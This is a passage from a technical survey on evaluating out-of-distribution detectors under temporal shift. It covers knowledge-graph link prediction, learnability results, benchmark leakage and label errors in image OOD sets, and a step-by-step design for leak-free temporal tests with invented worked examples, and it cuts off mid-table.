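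Confidence may still work well on later data. If the model assigns low probability to most of the new facts, 1/p_old will approximate Λ well. But this depends on what has changed, and the developer doesn't know p_new when building the detector.

### What the mixture of novelties does to the ranking

Later data usually contain several types of novelty, and each detector may be good at finding a different one. If a share w of the OOD items involve rare entities and the rest are novel contexts, the averaging rule from the comparison of text detectors gives

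AUROC = w × AUROC_rare + (1 − w) × AUROC_novel

*Decomposing Uncertainty in Probabilistic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Lee, 2025), the preprint that claimed a reversal, reports separate scores on rare entities and novel contexts for two detectors. A detector that flags entities with a low frequency in the training data scored 0.826 on rare entities and 0.421 on novel contexts. Support look-up scored 0.784 on rare entities and 1.000 on novel contexts. These results have not been reproduced, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about the detectors.

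| Share of rare entities among OOD items | Entity frequency | Support look-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.421 | 1.000 |
| 30% | 0.542 | 0.935 |
| 60% | 0.664 | 0.870 |
| 93% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.826 | 0.784 |

Support look-up leads by 0.579 on novel contexts and trails by 0.042 on rare entities, so its overall result depends on the mix of the two. About 30% of the preprint's OOD items were rare entities, which gives support look-up an overall lead of 0.39. It would lose only if rare entities made up more than about 93% of the items, since 0.579 / (0.579 + 0.042) is 0.93. If each detector led by a similar amount on the type it handles better, the order would flip nearer 50%.

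Support look-up's perfect score on novel contexts is circular, because the preprint defined those contexts by missing support and assumed that all ID items had support. This assumption gives every unsupported triple p_ID = 0 and an infinite density ratio. But many ordinary held-out facts also lack support. In a later, rewritten version of the preprint, Lee regrouped the held-out facts of two standard graphs without dates, FB15k-237 (general knowledge) and WN18RR (relations between words). In 39% of the test queries on FB15k-237 and 61% on WN18RR, the head had never appeared with the relation in training. A detector that treats missing support as proof of novelty would raise many false alarms on these graphs.

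Support look-up loses points on rare entities because of ties. If a share ρ of these triples have full support, they tie with the ID items. Each tie counts as half a point, so the AUROC is 1 − ρ/2. For ρ = 0.41 this gives 0.795, close to the reported 0.784. Lee's original proof omitted the half-point, which gave 0.59.

Combining the two scores is an obvious remedy, and the preprint's abstract claimed that any weighted average of them beats either one alone. Lee's rewritten version contains a counterexample. Suppose that every item of a given type has the same scores, and that half of the OOD items are rare entities and half are novel contexts:

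| Score | ID items | Rare entities | Novel contexts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Support | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 50% frequency, 50% support | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% frequency, 10% support | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

An equal mixture of support and frequency is perfect, but a mixture weighted mostly toward frequency does worse than support alone. A developer has to choose the weight, and the best weight again depends on the OOD items in the test.

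### An impossibility claim and its correction

The preprint also included a theorem to explain why existing methods fail on novel contexts. The theorem covers scores that depend only on the two entities in a triple, not on the relation between them. Some embedding models, for instance, learn a variance for each entity, which measures how uncertain its vector is, and score a triple by averaging its two entities' variances. A well-known entity has a low variance even when it appears with a relation for the first time.

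Lee argued that such a score must have an AUROC close to 0.5 on novel contexts. The proof assumed that an entity's frequency determines its variance, and that every novel-context triple has an in-distribution counterpart whose entities have similar frequencies. Lee reported that the second assumption held for all the novel-context triples in three graphs.

The flaw is that a counterpart for every OOD item doesn't make the two distributions alike. Lee's rewritten version shows this with a feature that equals 1 in 1% of ID items and 99% of OOD items, and 0 otherwise. Every OOD item has ID items with exactly the same feature value. A detector that uses the feature as its score ranks a pair correctly if the OOD item has a 1 and the ID item a 0, and earns half a point if they tie:

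AUROC = 0.99 × 0.99 + ½ × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.99

The corrected theorem depends on how far apart the distributions are. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the example, d is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If d is the distance between the entity features of ID and OOD items, every score based on those features satisfies

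|AUROC − ½| ≤ d − d²/2

To see why, split each distribution into a common part of size 1 − d and a remainder of size d. With probability (1 − d)², both items in a pair come from the common part, and the comparison is worth ½ on average. In all other cases, the detector can at best be right every time. The AUROC is therefore at most

½ × (1 − d)² + 1 − (1 − d)² = ½ + d − d²/2

Reversing the scores gives the lower limit.

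| Distance d | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 |

The original claim holds only when the ID and OOD triples contain the same pairs of entities equally often and differ just in their relations. In that case, d is 0, and every score that ignores the relation gets exactly 0.5. If the pair frequencies differ even modestly, such a score can be a useful detector.

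The theorem also explains less than the preprint claimed. The preprint applied it to a broad range of probabilistic models and ensembles, but many of these use the relation when they score a triple, as DistMult does. Lee's rewritten version acknowledges that the bound doesn't rule out ensembles or other models that use the relation. If such detectors do badly on novel contexts, something other than the bound must be the cause.

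### Can any detector work on every test?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study a more general question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. They call OOD detection learnable under AUROC if some algorithm, trained on ID data alone, converges to the best AUROC its class of detectors can reach as the amount of training data grows. The same guaranteed rate of convergence must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

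If every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution distributions is allowed, learnability is impossible for any class containing two detectors that rank some two items in opposite orders. Fang and colleagues prove this with a condition that closely resembles the mixture calculation. A single detector's AUROC on a mixture is the average of its AUROCs on the parts. Learnability requires the best achievable AUROCs to average in the same way, even though they may belong to different detectors.

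The bell curves violate this condition. The best AUROC is 0.92 whether the OOD numbers are centred on 2 or on −2, so the average is also 0.92. On an equal mixture of the two, the best detector flags numbers far from 0 and reaches only 0.86. A training set of ID numbers gives no information about which side the OOD numbers will come from, so no algorithm can choose the right detector for both cases.

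Much of the difficulty comes from the overlap between the curves. But Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD items never overlap, if the class of detectors has limited complexity and the set of possible inputs is large enough.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under some conditions. If ID and OOD data don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, a suitably flexible class of detectors is learnable under AUROC if and only if it contains a perfect detector for every allowed pair of ID and OOD distributions. Digital images are finite in number, but the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images has about 7,400 digits, so finiteness alone helps little in practice. A more useful result assumes a finite number of ID distributions. Under an error measure that uses a threshold, detection is then learnable if and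 only if a single classifier can be almost optimal for the ID data and all the allowed OOD data at once. They conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different scenarios instead of expecting a universal one.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one guarantee must cover all cases, from non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement where the amount of data needed can vary by case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. This helps when the obstacle is a shortage of data, but it doesn't help with the bell curves, because even unlimited ID data would not show which side the OOD numbers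 lie on.

### When detectors trained without labels must fail

Some image detectors train without class labels. They learn a substitute task, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph, then measure how far a new image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that such detectors fail under a condition they call label blindness.

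Suppose an image has two independent parts, such as the identity of a face and its expression, and the network can solve its substitute task from identity alone. The theorem assumes that training discards everything the task doesn't need, so the representation contains no information about expression. If the ID classes are some expressions and the OOD classes are others, the two groups have identical distributions in the representation. Then d = 0 again and the AUROC is 0.5, whichever expressions are chosen as ID classes.

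To test for this, Yang and colleagues created the Adjacent OOD benchmark, which treats a random 25% of a dataset's classes as OOD. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three repetitions.

| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, trained with labels | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Distance, trained to match altered copies (SimCLR) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
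| Distance, trained to recognise rotations | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CLIPN, pretrained on captioned images | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Distance here means Mahalanobis distance. The CLIPN results use the best of its three scoring rules for cars and food; another rule reaches 0.59 on faces. CLIPN does well on cars and food, probably because captions in its pretraining data often name car models and dishes. But captions with the word "angry" sometimes accompany pictures without a human face.

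Real networks meet the theorem's strict assumptions only approximately. SimCLR's 0.64 on food shows that its representation kept some information about the classes. Yang and colleagues point out that label-free methods can also do well on ordinary near-OOD and far-OOD tests, where the images differ in ways unrelated to the labels. A label-free detector can therefore beat a labelled one on a far-OOD benchmark and lose to it on an adjacent one. Such a detector may also be good enough in practice. If a clinic only wants to know whether a patient has any disease, classifying a new disease with the known ones does no harm.

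Yang and colleagues connect the problem with time because a medical image collection assembled today cannot include future diseases, some of which may look much like the diseases already in it.

### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

The criticism by Li and colleagues also applies to detectors that use labels. A classifier may be unsure about an input, or represent it unusually, even when the input comes from the training distribution. It can also be confident about an input from a different distribution, or represent it much like the training data.

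Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features largely overlapped, and a distance detector scored an AUROC of 0.54. Confidence detectors can also mistake ID images for OOD ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tested confidence detectors on separating these photographs from images of new classes, the detectors scored only about 0.6.

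Another experiment shows why no single distance works best for all OOD data. Li and colleagues restricted a distance detector to the feature directions that best separated ID from OOD images, which required access to the OOD images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD collection made the detector worse on others, just as the best rule for one bell curve was the worst for the other.

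A model of the ID data alone doesn't solve the problem either. In the bell-curve example, a density model centred on 0 fits the ID numbers perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.86 for OOD numbers centred on 2. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the ID data very badly but raises its AUROC towards the ideal 0.92, because the model then assigns lower probability to larger numbers.

Li and colleagues also respond to several proposed remedies:

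- **Larger models** help, but slowly. Even for the largest one they tested, a classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images had an AUROC more than 5 points short of perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes.
- **Ensembles** and similar methods measure uncertainty about the model itself. This uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, whether or not OOD inputs exist.
- **Outlier Exposure** improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but it cost more than 10% in accuracy on known classes whose appearance had changed.

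Part of their evidence depends on the rule for labeling examples as ID or OOD. One test uses a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and counts sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI, as OOD. A detector based on the model's confidence misses more than 95% of them. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so under a rule that treats covariate shift as ID, the detector would be right to accept them.

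The random-tail test is an exception to their argument, because there the model's confidence does measure the right thing. This advantage comes from training on random negatives. Li and colleagues studied a similar situation with photographs. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for everything else. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, a link predictor can recognise a random triple such as (Warsaw, capital of, physics) as an outsider because it resembles the random negatives used in training. The predictor may miss a true fact from next year, which can resemble the recorded triples much more than the random ones.

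## How do you build a temporal test without giving the answer away?

A temporal test gives the answer away when a detector can work out an item's label without recognising anything unfamiliar. It might use a date, a count that includes the test data, or the correct answer itself. Each of the seven steps below removes one such shortcut. They all use the same example, a small invented register of where people live and work.

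| Date | Triple | Period |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | (Ana, lives in, Leeds) | Training |
| May 2021 | (Ana, works in, Leeds) | Training |
| September 2021 | (Ben, lives in, York) | Training |
| January 2022 | (Ben, works in, Hull) | Training |
| June 2022 | (Cleo, lives in, York) | Training |
| February 2023 | (Ben, lives in, Hull) | Calibration |
| January 2024 | (Ana, lives in, Leeds) | Test |
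| March 2024 | (Ana, works in, York) | Test |
| May 2024 | (Cleo, works in, York) | Test |
| September 2024 | (Dev, lives in, Leeds) | Test |

A link predictor trains on the first five triples and then answers the four test queries. Its answers and confidences are also invented.

| Query | Model's answer | Confidence | Recorded answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ana, lives in, ?) | Leeds | 0.90 | Leeds | Right |
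| (Ana, works in, ?) | Leeds | 0.85 | York | Wrong |
| (Cleo, works in, ?) | York | 0.50 | York | Right |
| (Dev, lives in, ?) | York | 0.45 | Leeds | Wrong |

### Step 1: Fix the dates before looking at results

The model learns from the training period. The calibration period is for setting anything adjustable, such as a detector's threshold or the weights in a combined score, and the test period is only for scoring. A researcher who can move the cutoff dates after seeing the results can pick the year in which a favourite method wins. In the malware comparison, for instance, the neural network beat the linear classifier only in 2016.

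In the rewritten knowledge-graph preprint, Lee recommends choosing all three periods before examining any test outcome, and freezing the model and the detector before the test period begins. Lee proposes this design for future work and has not run it, because the preprint's graphs are all undated. For one of them, CoDEx-S, Lee did write down the main comparisons before downloading the data. Lee labels an analysis added after the results were known as an explanation, not a prediction.

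The plan should also specify which answers the model may give. When Lee restricted DistMult to tails that had already appeared with the relation, its accuracy rose from 10.6% to 25.8% on FB15k-237 but fell from 38.2% to 28.1% on WN18RR. For 28% of the WN18RR queries, the shorter list contained none of the recorded answers. In the register, the same restriction would rule out York, the right answer to both "works in" queries.

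### Step 2: Count from the training data only

Suppose a developer computes support from the whole register. The test triple (Cleo, works in, York) then counts as support for itself, because it adds Cleo to the people with a workplace and York to the workplaces. Dev gains support in the same way. All four of the model's answers look familiar, so support look-up flags none of them. If the developer counts only triples from the training period, it flags the answers about Cleo and Dev.

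Correct counts can still leak the answer if the detector looks up the wrong triple. In use, a detector has to judge the answer that the model gave, at a time when nobody knows the right one. In a benchmark, the right answer is in the test file, and a careless program may look that up instead. Lee shows the effect with two queries. With names in place of Lee's letters, the training triples are:

- (Eva, works in, Bath)
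- (Finn, works in, Bath)
- (Gus, works in, Derby)
- (Gus, lives in, Ely)

Eva now works in Derby and Finn in Ely. The model answers "Derby" to both queries, so it is right about Eva and wrong about Finn. A look-up score of 1 means missing support.

| Query | Model's answer | Recorded answer | Look-up on the model's answer | Look-up on the recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Eva, works in, ?) | Derby | Derby | 0 | 0 |
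| (Finn, works in, ?) | Derby | Ely | 0 | 1 |

Derby has appeared as a workplace in training and Ely has not. A detector that looks up the training counts of the model's answers gives both queries the same score and gets an AUROC of 0.5. One that looks up the counts of the recorded answers gets an AUROC of 1, even though those counts also come only from training. Lee offers this example as proof that such a leak is possible and does not claim to have found it in any study. In the register, using the recorded answers instead of the model's raises the AUROC of support look-up from 0.50 to 0.75.

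However, a detector that screens facts submitted by editors can legitimately look up a triple's tail, because its input is the whole triple.

### When the "unfamiliar" class was in the training data

Many detectors learn what is normal from a set of ID examples, which must not include the class that the benchmark calls OOD. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes a test on business documents that broke this rule. Memos were the OOD class, but the model had trained on memos, and the detector had learned what was normal from those same memos. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, because the test counted it as wrong when it correctly treated memos as familiar.

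Balachandran then removed the memos and retrained the model. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Memos in the training data? | Detector under study | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| No | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

A simpler fix gave a similar result. Balachandran kept the original model and used advertisements, which it had never trained on, as the OOD class. The detector then scored 0.936.

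The last column can help diagnose this kind of leak. The supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of both groups, so it isn't a usable detector, but it shows whether the model's features contain the information needed to separate them. For a class that was in the training data, they almost always do, because the model learned to tell that class from the others. An ordinary detector, which is fitted only on ID examples, scores the same class as familiar. Balachandran therefore suspects a leak when the supervised AUROC is at least 0.95 and the best ordinary detector scores below 0.65. A class that is new but hard to detect tends not to be perfectly separable even with labels. For example, posts from a Mac hardware newsgroup that was held out of training gave a supervised AUROC of 0.88, and no ordinary detector scored above 0.60.

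To validate the diagnostic, Balachandran deliberately leaked classes in 20 image tests and prepared 32 clean ones. The diagnostic caught 18 of the 20 leaks and raised one false alarm. These 52 tests reuse only four networks, so they are far from independent. In a more convincing comparison, Balachandran kept the network and the OOD class fixed and only removed that class from the examples of normal data. The best ordinary detector's score then rose from a range of 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00, and the diagnostic raised no alarms in these 20 cases.

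Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairings of ID and OOD image collections. The diagnostic flagged only one, a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. That pair is hard because the broad classes of CIFAR-10 overlap with the finer ones of CIFAR-100, but it contains no leak. Standard image benchmarks therefore appear to be free of this fault, which arises when someone turns a class of the training data into an OOD class.

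A negative result from the diagnostic is only weak evidence that there is no leak. The leak in the memos inspired the diagnostic, yet it detected that leak in only two of five runs when it used the model's ordinary features. Refitting the detector without the suspect class is a better check. In graph data, the equivalent mistake is to pick some entities as "new" after training and leave their triples in the training data.

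### Step 3: Choose a label rule that no competing detector computes

If the register's designer labels an answer OOD when it involves an unseen entity or missing support, the answers about Cleo and Dev are OOD, and support look-up scores 1.00. If the designer instead labels each answer by whether it was wrong, the same detector scores 0.50 on the same four answers, because it flags the correct answer about Cleo and misses the wrong one about Ana, who has a new job.

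The error rule is the better main label because it depends on the later record, which no detector has seen. By contrast, a detector could rebuild the OOD labels in Lee's original preprint from counts alone, because that test defined rare entities by their frequency and novel contexts by missing support. If the label is whether the model ranks the recorded tail first, a score-based detector that is given this tail can also compute the label exactly from the model's scores. The detector should receive only the answer that the model gave.

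Groups based on novelty are still useful as diagnostics. Separate results for unseen entities, novel contexts and changed facts show where a detector fails, provided that the report also gives the score of the rule that defined the groups and states how that rule counts support. Suppose the training data contain (Ana, manages, Ben) and a later triple is (Ben, manages, Ana). Both people have support if the rule pools heads and tails, as the original preprint did, but neither does if it counts the two roles separately.

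Circularity can also enter after the labels are fixed. Balachandran had reported that the gap between supervised and ordinary detectors grows as OOD classes get closer to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79. But the measure of closeness was itself a detector's score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035, and Balachandran retracted the finding.

The error rule can also count correct answers as errors, because the record may be incomplete. Lee took 3,381 FB15k-237 queries and added answers from another part of the held-out data. This turned between 122 and 160 supposed errors into correct answers, depending on the training run, and raised average accuracy from 38.3% to 42.5%. On WN18RR, the extra answers changed far fewer labels but reversed the ranking of two detectors in two of three runs. Benchmark builders should therefore check a sample of the recorded errors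 by hand.

### What hand checks found in image benchmarks

Relying on class lists is no safer. A photograph is OOD for ImageNet if it shows none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and most benchmark makers relied on the source collection's labels to ensure this. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the commonly used OOD collections. The table gives the share of images that showed an ImageNet class, excluding unclear cases.

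| OOD collection | Images that are really ID |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping classes, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from individual pictures, such as a photograph of the sky that happens to include a plane.

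ID images hidden in an OOD test set lower every detector's score, and they lower the scores of good detectors most. In a photograph of a desert road, a strong network detected a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and rightly assigned high confidence. The benchmark counted this as a missed OOD image. A weaker network missed the pole and assigned low confidence, which the benchmark scored as correct. On Places, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.70. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from four collections, the false positive rate fell more for a Mahalanobis detector than for maximum softmax probability on all four, so the ID images had hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

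Their replacement is NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers inspected every image themselves and dropped any that were ambiguous or contained a partly visible ImageNet object. They chose varied and difficult classes, so a detector's average score on NINCO doesn't estimate its performance on everyday photographs.

The opposite fault is an OOD image among the ID data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,597 images in the ImageNet validation set that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any class. Two annotators judged each image separately, using reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third joined them to settle disagreements.

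| Verdict | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OOD, with a known label | 655 | 25.2% |
| ID after all | 962 | 37.0% |
| Ambiguous | 980 | 37.7% |

The 655 OOD images are only 1.3% of the 50,000 in the validation set, so they barely distort a benchmark that counts them as ID. They are more interesting as a separate test. With the best of 21 detectors for each set, the strong network EVA02-L wrongly accepted 65.0% of the 655 images and 16.9% of NINCO images, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. One reason is that the people who built ImageNet had already mistaken each of the 655 images for one of its classes. Another may be that these images went through the same collection process as the ID data, which leaves fewer differences of style for a detector to exploit.

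Rozumnyi and colleagues also measured how much detectors improve when given the names of the OOD classes. Some detectors for models trained on images and text compare an image with a list of names outside the known classes. These detectors wrongly accepted 58.6% of the OOD images on average with the best list a developer could have drawn up in advance, but only 13.8% with the correct names. A list of the entities that will appear after the cutoff would help a detector in a temporal test in the same way.

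### Step 4: Separate unseen from rare entities

Cleo is a rare entity with one training triple, and Dev is an unseen entity with none. The model has no trained vector for Dev, so the designer must state how the model handles him. The register's model uses the average of the three known people's vectors. It could also use a random vector, compute one from Dev's name or refuse to answer. Each choice produces a different confidence and so a different test.

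The benchmark should report results separately for the two kinds of entity, because checking names against a list from the training data finds only the unseen ones. If "Dev" is the same person as an earlier "D. Rao", the benchmark will wrongly count Dev as unseen, so someone should check for different names that refer to the same person.

Leaving out unseen entities is acceptable if the report gives the number. Lee excluded 28 of 20,466 test triples on FB15k-237 and 210 of 3,134 (6.7%) on WN18RR for this reason. In the register, leaving out Dev would remove one of the two errors.

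### A pretrained model has its own cutoff

A model can compute a vector for a new entity from its name, but the language model that encodes the name may have been trained on text about that entity. TransFIR, the forecasting method of Zhao and colleagues, encodes names with BERT, which was released in 2018 and trained on books and Wikipedia. Three of their graphs cover events from 2005 to 2018, so an entity can be absent from a graph's training data but present in BERT's. The study doesn't measure how much this helps, but replacing BERT with a model trained only on text from before the test period would show it.

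The same problem affects any later data about events that a model's pretraining text may already cover. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) gives the example of a language model that associates "Enron" with "bankrupt" and is then tested on forecasting from a date before the bankruptcy. In a temporal OOD test, such a model answers correctly and confidently about supposedly new facts, so these items look familiar and the test no longer contains the shift.

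*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect on 120 series of web-search data. Two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. Their forecast errors were about 13% higher after that date than before it. The errors of two models that had trained on other time series changed by less than 2%, so the later period was probably not much harder to forecast.

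*Test of Time* (2025), however, tested eight language models on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months and found no decline in performance after the models' cutoffs. This could mean either that nothing had leaked or that the leak didn't affect questions of this kind, so steady performance is poor evidence that a test is free of leaks.

Asking the model to ignore what it knows does not work either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that a model can avoid mentioning later events in its reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes such failures to models being unable to judge reliably which of their knowledge is too recent. It instead proposes a program that splits the model's reasoning into single claims, checks the date of each and bases the forecast only on the verified ones.

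The simplest protection is to use test data from after the cutoff of every pretrained component, as *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* recommends. This can rule out much of the available test data. If the register's model used name vectors from a language model with a cutoff of June 2024, only Dev's triple would still count as future data. The test also becomes outdated when a newer model replaces the old one. *Time Machine GPT* instead trains language models only on text from before a stated date, which keeps old test data usable but rules out the strongest current models. *Beyond Known Facts* (2026) proposes generating temporal facts that no model has seen. This avoids the overlap, but the changes in those facts are only as realistic as the generator makes them.

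### Step 5: Add random and hard corruptions of the same items

Wu and colleagues tested random corruption and temporal shift on different networks. A designer can instead keep the dataset fixed by building three tests, or arms, from the same queries. In all three, the detector should accept the same right answers, and only the source of the wrong answers differs.

In the register, every arm contains the model's two right answers, about Ana's home and Cleo's work. For the other two queries, the first arm uses the model's wrong answers. The second uses hard negatives, which are cities that someone has confirmed are wrong, and the third uses random entities. The model assigns a confidence of 0.10 to Hull as Ana's workplace, 0.30 to Hull as Dev's home, and almost none to the random answers.

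| Source of the wrong answers | (Ana, works in, ?) | (Dev, lives in, ?) | AUROC of low confidence | AUROC of support look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's errors on later data | Leeds | York | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Hard negatives | Hull | Hull | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Random entities | Ben | Cleo | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Both detectors do better on random answers than on the model's errors, for different reasons. A random answer might name a person as a workplace. The model gives that answer almost no confidence, and it has no support because no person has ever appeared as a workplace. But the model gives high confidence to the answer that Ana works in Leeds, because she used to work there, and this triple has full support. The first arm, which uses the model's own errors, is hard for the confidence detector by design because those errors are the answers the model scored highest, as are the errors users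 face.

Four invented items can't show which detector is better. With thousands of real ones, if the detectors ranked differently between rows, the wrong answers would have to be the cause, because the queries and right answers are the same. To test novelty in submitted facts, a designer can use the same layout with complete triples, as long as the labels don't come from the model's ranking of their tails.

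### Step 6: Match the entities and report what was lost

If the wrong answers mostly involve obscure people, a detector can do well by flagging obscurity. Using the same entity pairs for ID and OOD items, as Lee suggests, removes this shortcut because any score that ignores the relation then performs at chance.

The register has one such pair. The right answer (Ana, lives in, Leeds) and the wrong answer (Ana, works in, Leeds) involve the same two entities, so entity frequency cannot separate them. The model's confidence does, at 0.90 for the right answer and 0.85 for the wrong one. The answers about Cleo and Dev have no counterpart, so matching discards half of the test, including its only unseen entity and its only novel context. An unseen entity can never have a match among familiar items, so a matched test can complement the full test but not replace it.

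When exact matches are scarce, Lee recommends reporting how many items remain, how well the two sides balance and how far the results depend on the matching rule. A statistical test that finds no difference between the sides doesn't prove they are alike.

Even a sensible exclusion can change what a test measures. Lee dropped 3,408 of 13,709 FB15k-237 test queries because they also occurred in the validation data.

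| FB15k-237 test queries | More than one recorded answer | Head never seen with the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (10,301) | 9.8% | 45.1% |
| Dropped (3,408) | 46.9% | 3.7% |

The exclusion raised the share of queries whose head had no support from about 35% to 45%. This change matters for support look-up, and readers could not have inferred it from the number of dropped queries alone.

### Step 7: Run blind baselines and the label rule itself

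A blind baseline doesn't use the model under test. If it scores as well as the real detectors, their scores don't show that they get any information from the model.

The best evidence for this step comes from membership inference, the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. Developers of language models often keep that data secret, so researchers built tests from dates. WikiMIA, a widely used example, takes Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 as members and pages on events from 2023 onwards as non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) wrote a program that labels a text a member if all the dates it mentions fall before 2023. A second program learned from labelled examples which words are typical of members. The table shows the share of members that each method correctly identified at a false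 positive rate of 5%.

| Method | Consults the language model? | Members caught |
|---|---|---|
| Best published attack | Yes | 43.2% |
| Dates in the text | No | 52.3% |
| Words in the text | No | 94.7% |

Blind methods beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined, though sometimes narrowly (on one dataset, the AUROCs were 0.799 and 0.796). Unlike many attacks, the word classifier also had the advantage of training on labelled members and non-members. The result shows that we can't tell from these tests whether the attacks work, but it doesn't prove that the attacks are useless.

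Shortening the gap between the two periods helps but may not remove the problem. One dataset compares scientific papers from February 2023 with those from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a label from a conference with a March deadline. At a false positive rate of 1%, a blind method still caught 2.7% of members and the best attack caught 2.5%, both close to the 1% expected from guessing.

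Later studies adopted the check, but the flawed tests remain in use. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied blind classifiers to newer text and image benchmarks and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) still reports results on WikiMIA and an updated version because few other tests work with closed models. It acknowledges that both probably have the temporal flaw.

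In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members (texts a language model was trained on) with non-members so that wording would not give the answer away. They used a model with public training data and first collected non-members from the same sources as those data. A search program then selected members with a similar mix of words and, where known, similar dates and quality. On the matched data, a blind word classifier, which sees only the text and not the model's output, had an average AUROC of 0.50 over nine kinds of text, and every kind fell between 0.48 and 0.52. They found no suitable match for four other kinds, including Wikipedia. The best attacks averaged 0.68 on the matched data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, the AUROC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

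Matching on dates suits membership inference, where time is a nuisance variable, but in a temporal OOD test it would remove the shift being tested. The error rule avoids this problem because right and wrong answers both come from the later period, so the fact that an item is recent doesn't help a detector tell them apart. Dates within that period can still help. In the register, a date reader that ranks later items as more suspicious scores 0.75.

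| Detector | Consults the model? | AUROC on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Yes | 0.75 |
| Later date | No | 0.75 |
| Few training triples for the head entity | No | 0.63 |
| Support look-up | No | 0.50 |
| Novelty rule from step 3 | No | 0.50 |

The confidence detector does no better than the date reader. In a real test, the designer could compare only items from the same month, which would return the date reader to an AUROC of 0.5. The date-only and head-only baselines have the same AUROC in all three arms of step 5 because the arms share their queries. If either baseline's AUROC differed between arms, the construction would contain a mistake.

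Sometimes no simple feature captures the difference between the two sides. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead repeats the whole procedure with a second model pretrained on entirely different data, and counts only the accuracy above that baseline as a real signal. For a graph, this second model could be a link predictor trained on other facts. If its confidence predicted the first model's errors equally well, those errors would be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to what the first model had learned.

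## Which scores and comparisons are fair?

Comparing detectors fairly requires first defining what they should predict. Recognising that an item is OOD is a different task from recognising that the model's answer is wrong, and a detector that is better at one can be worse at the other.

### Ten queries and two outcomes

Suppose a link predictor answers ten queries, six of them correctly. Four of the queries are OOD under some novelty rule, and the predictor gets two of those right. A confidence detector and a novelty detector each sort the queries from least to most suspicious. The system gives answers in that order up to a cutoff and withholds the rest. Selective risk is the share of the given answers that are wrong.

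| Queries answered | Confidence detector: next query | Selective risk | Novelty detector: next query | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ID, right | 0.00 | ID, right | 0.00 |
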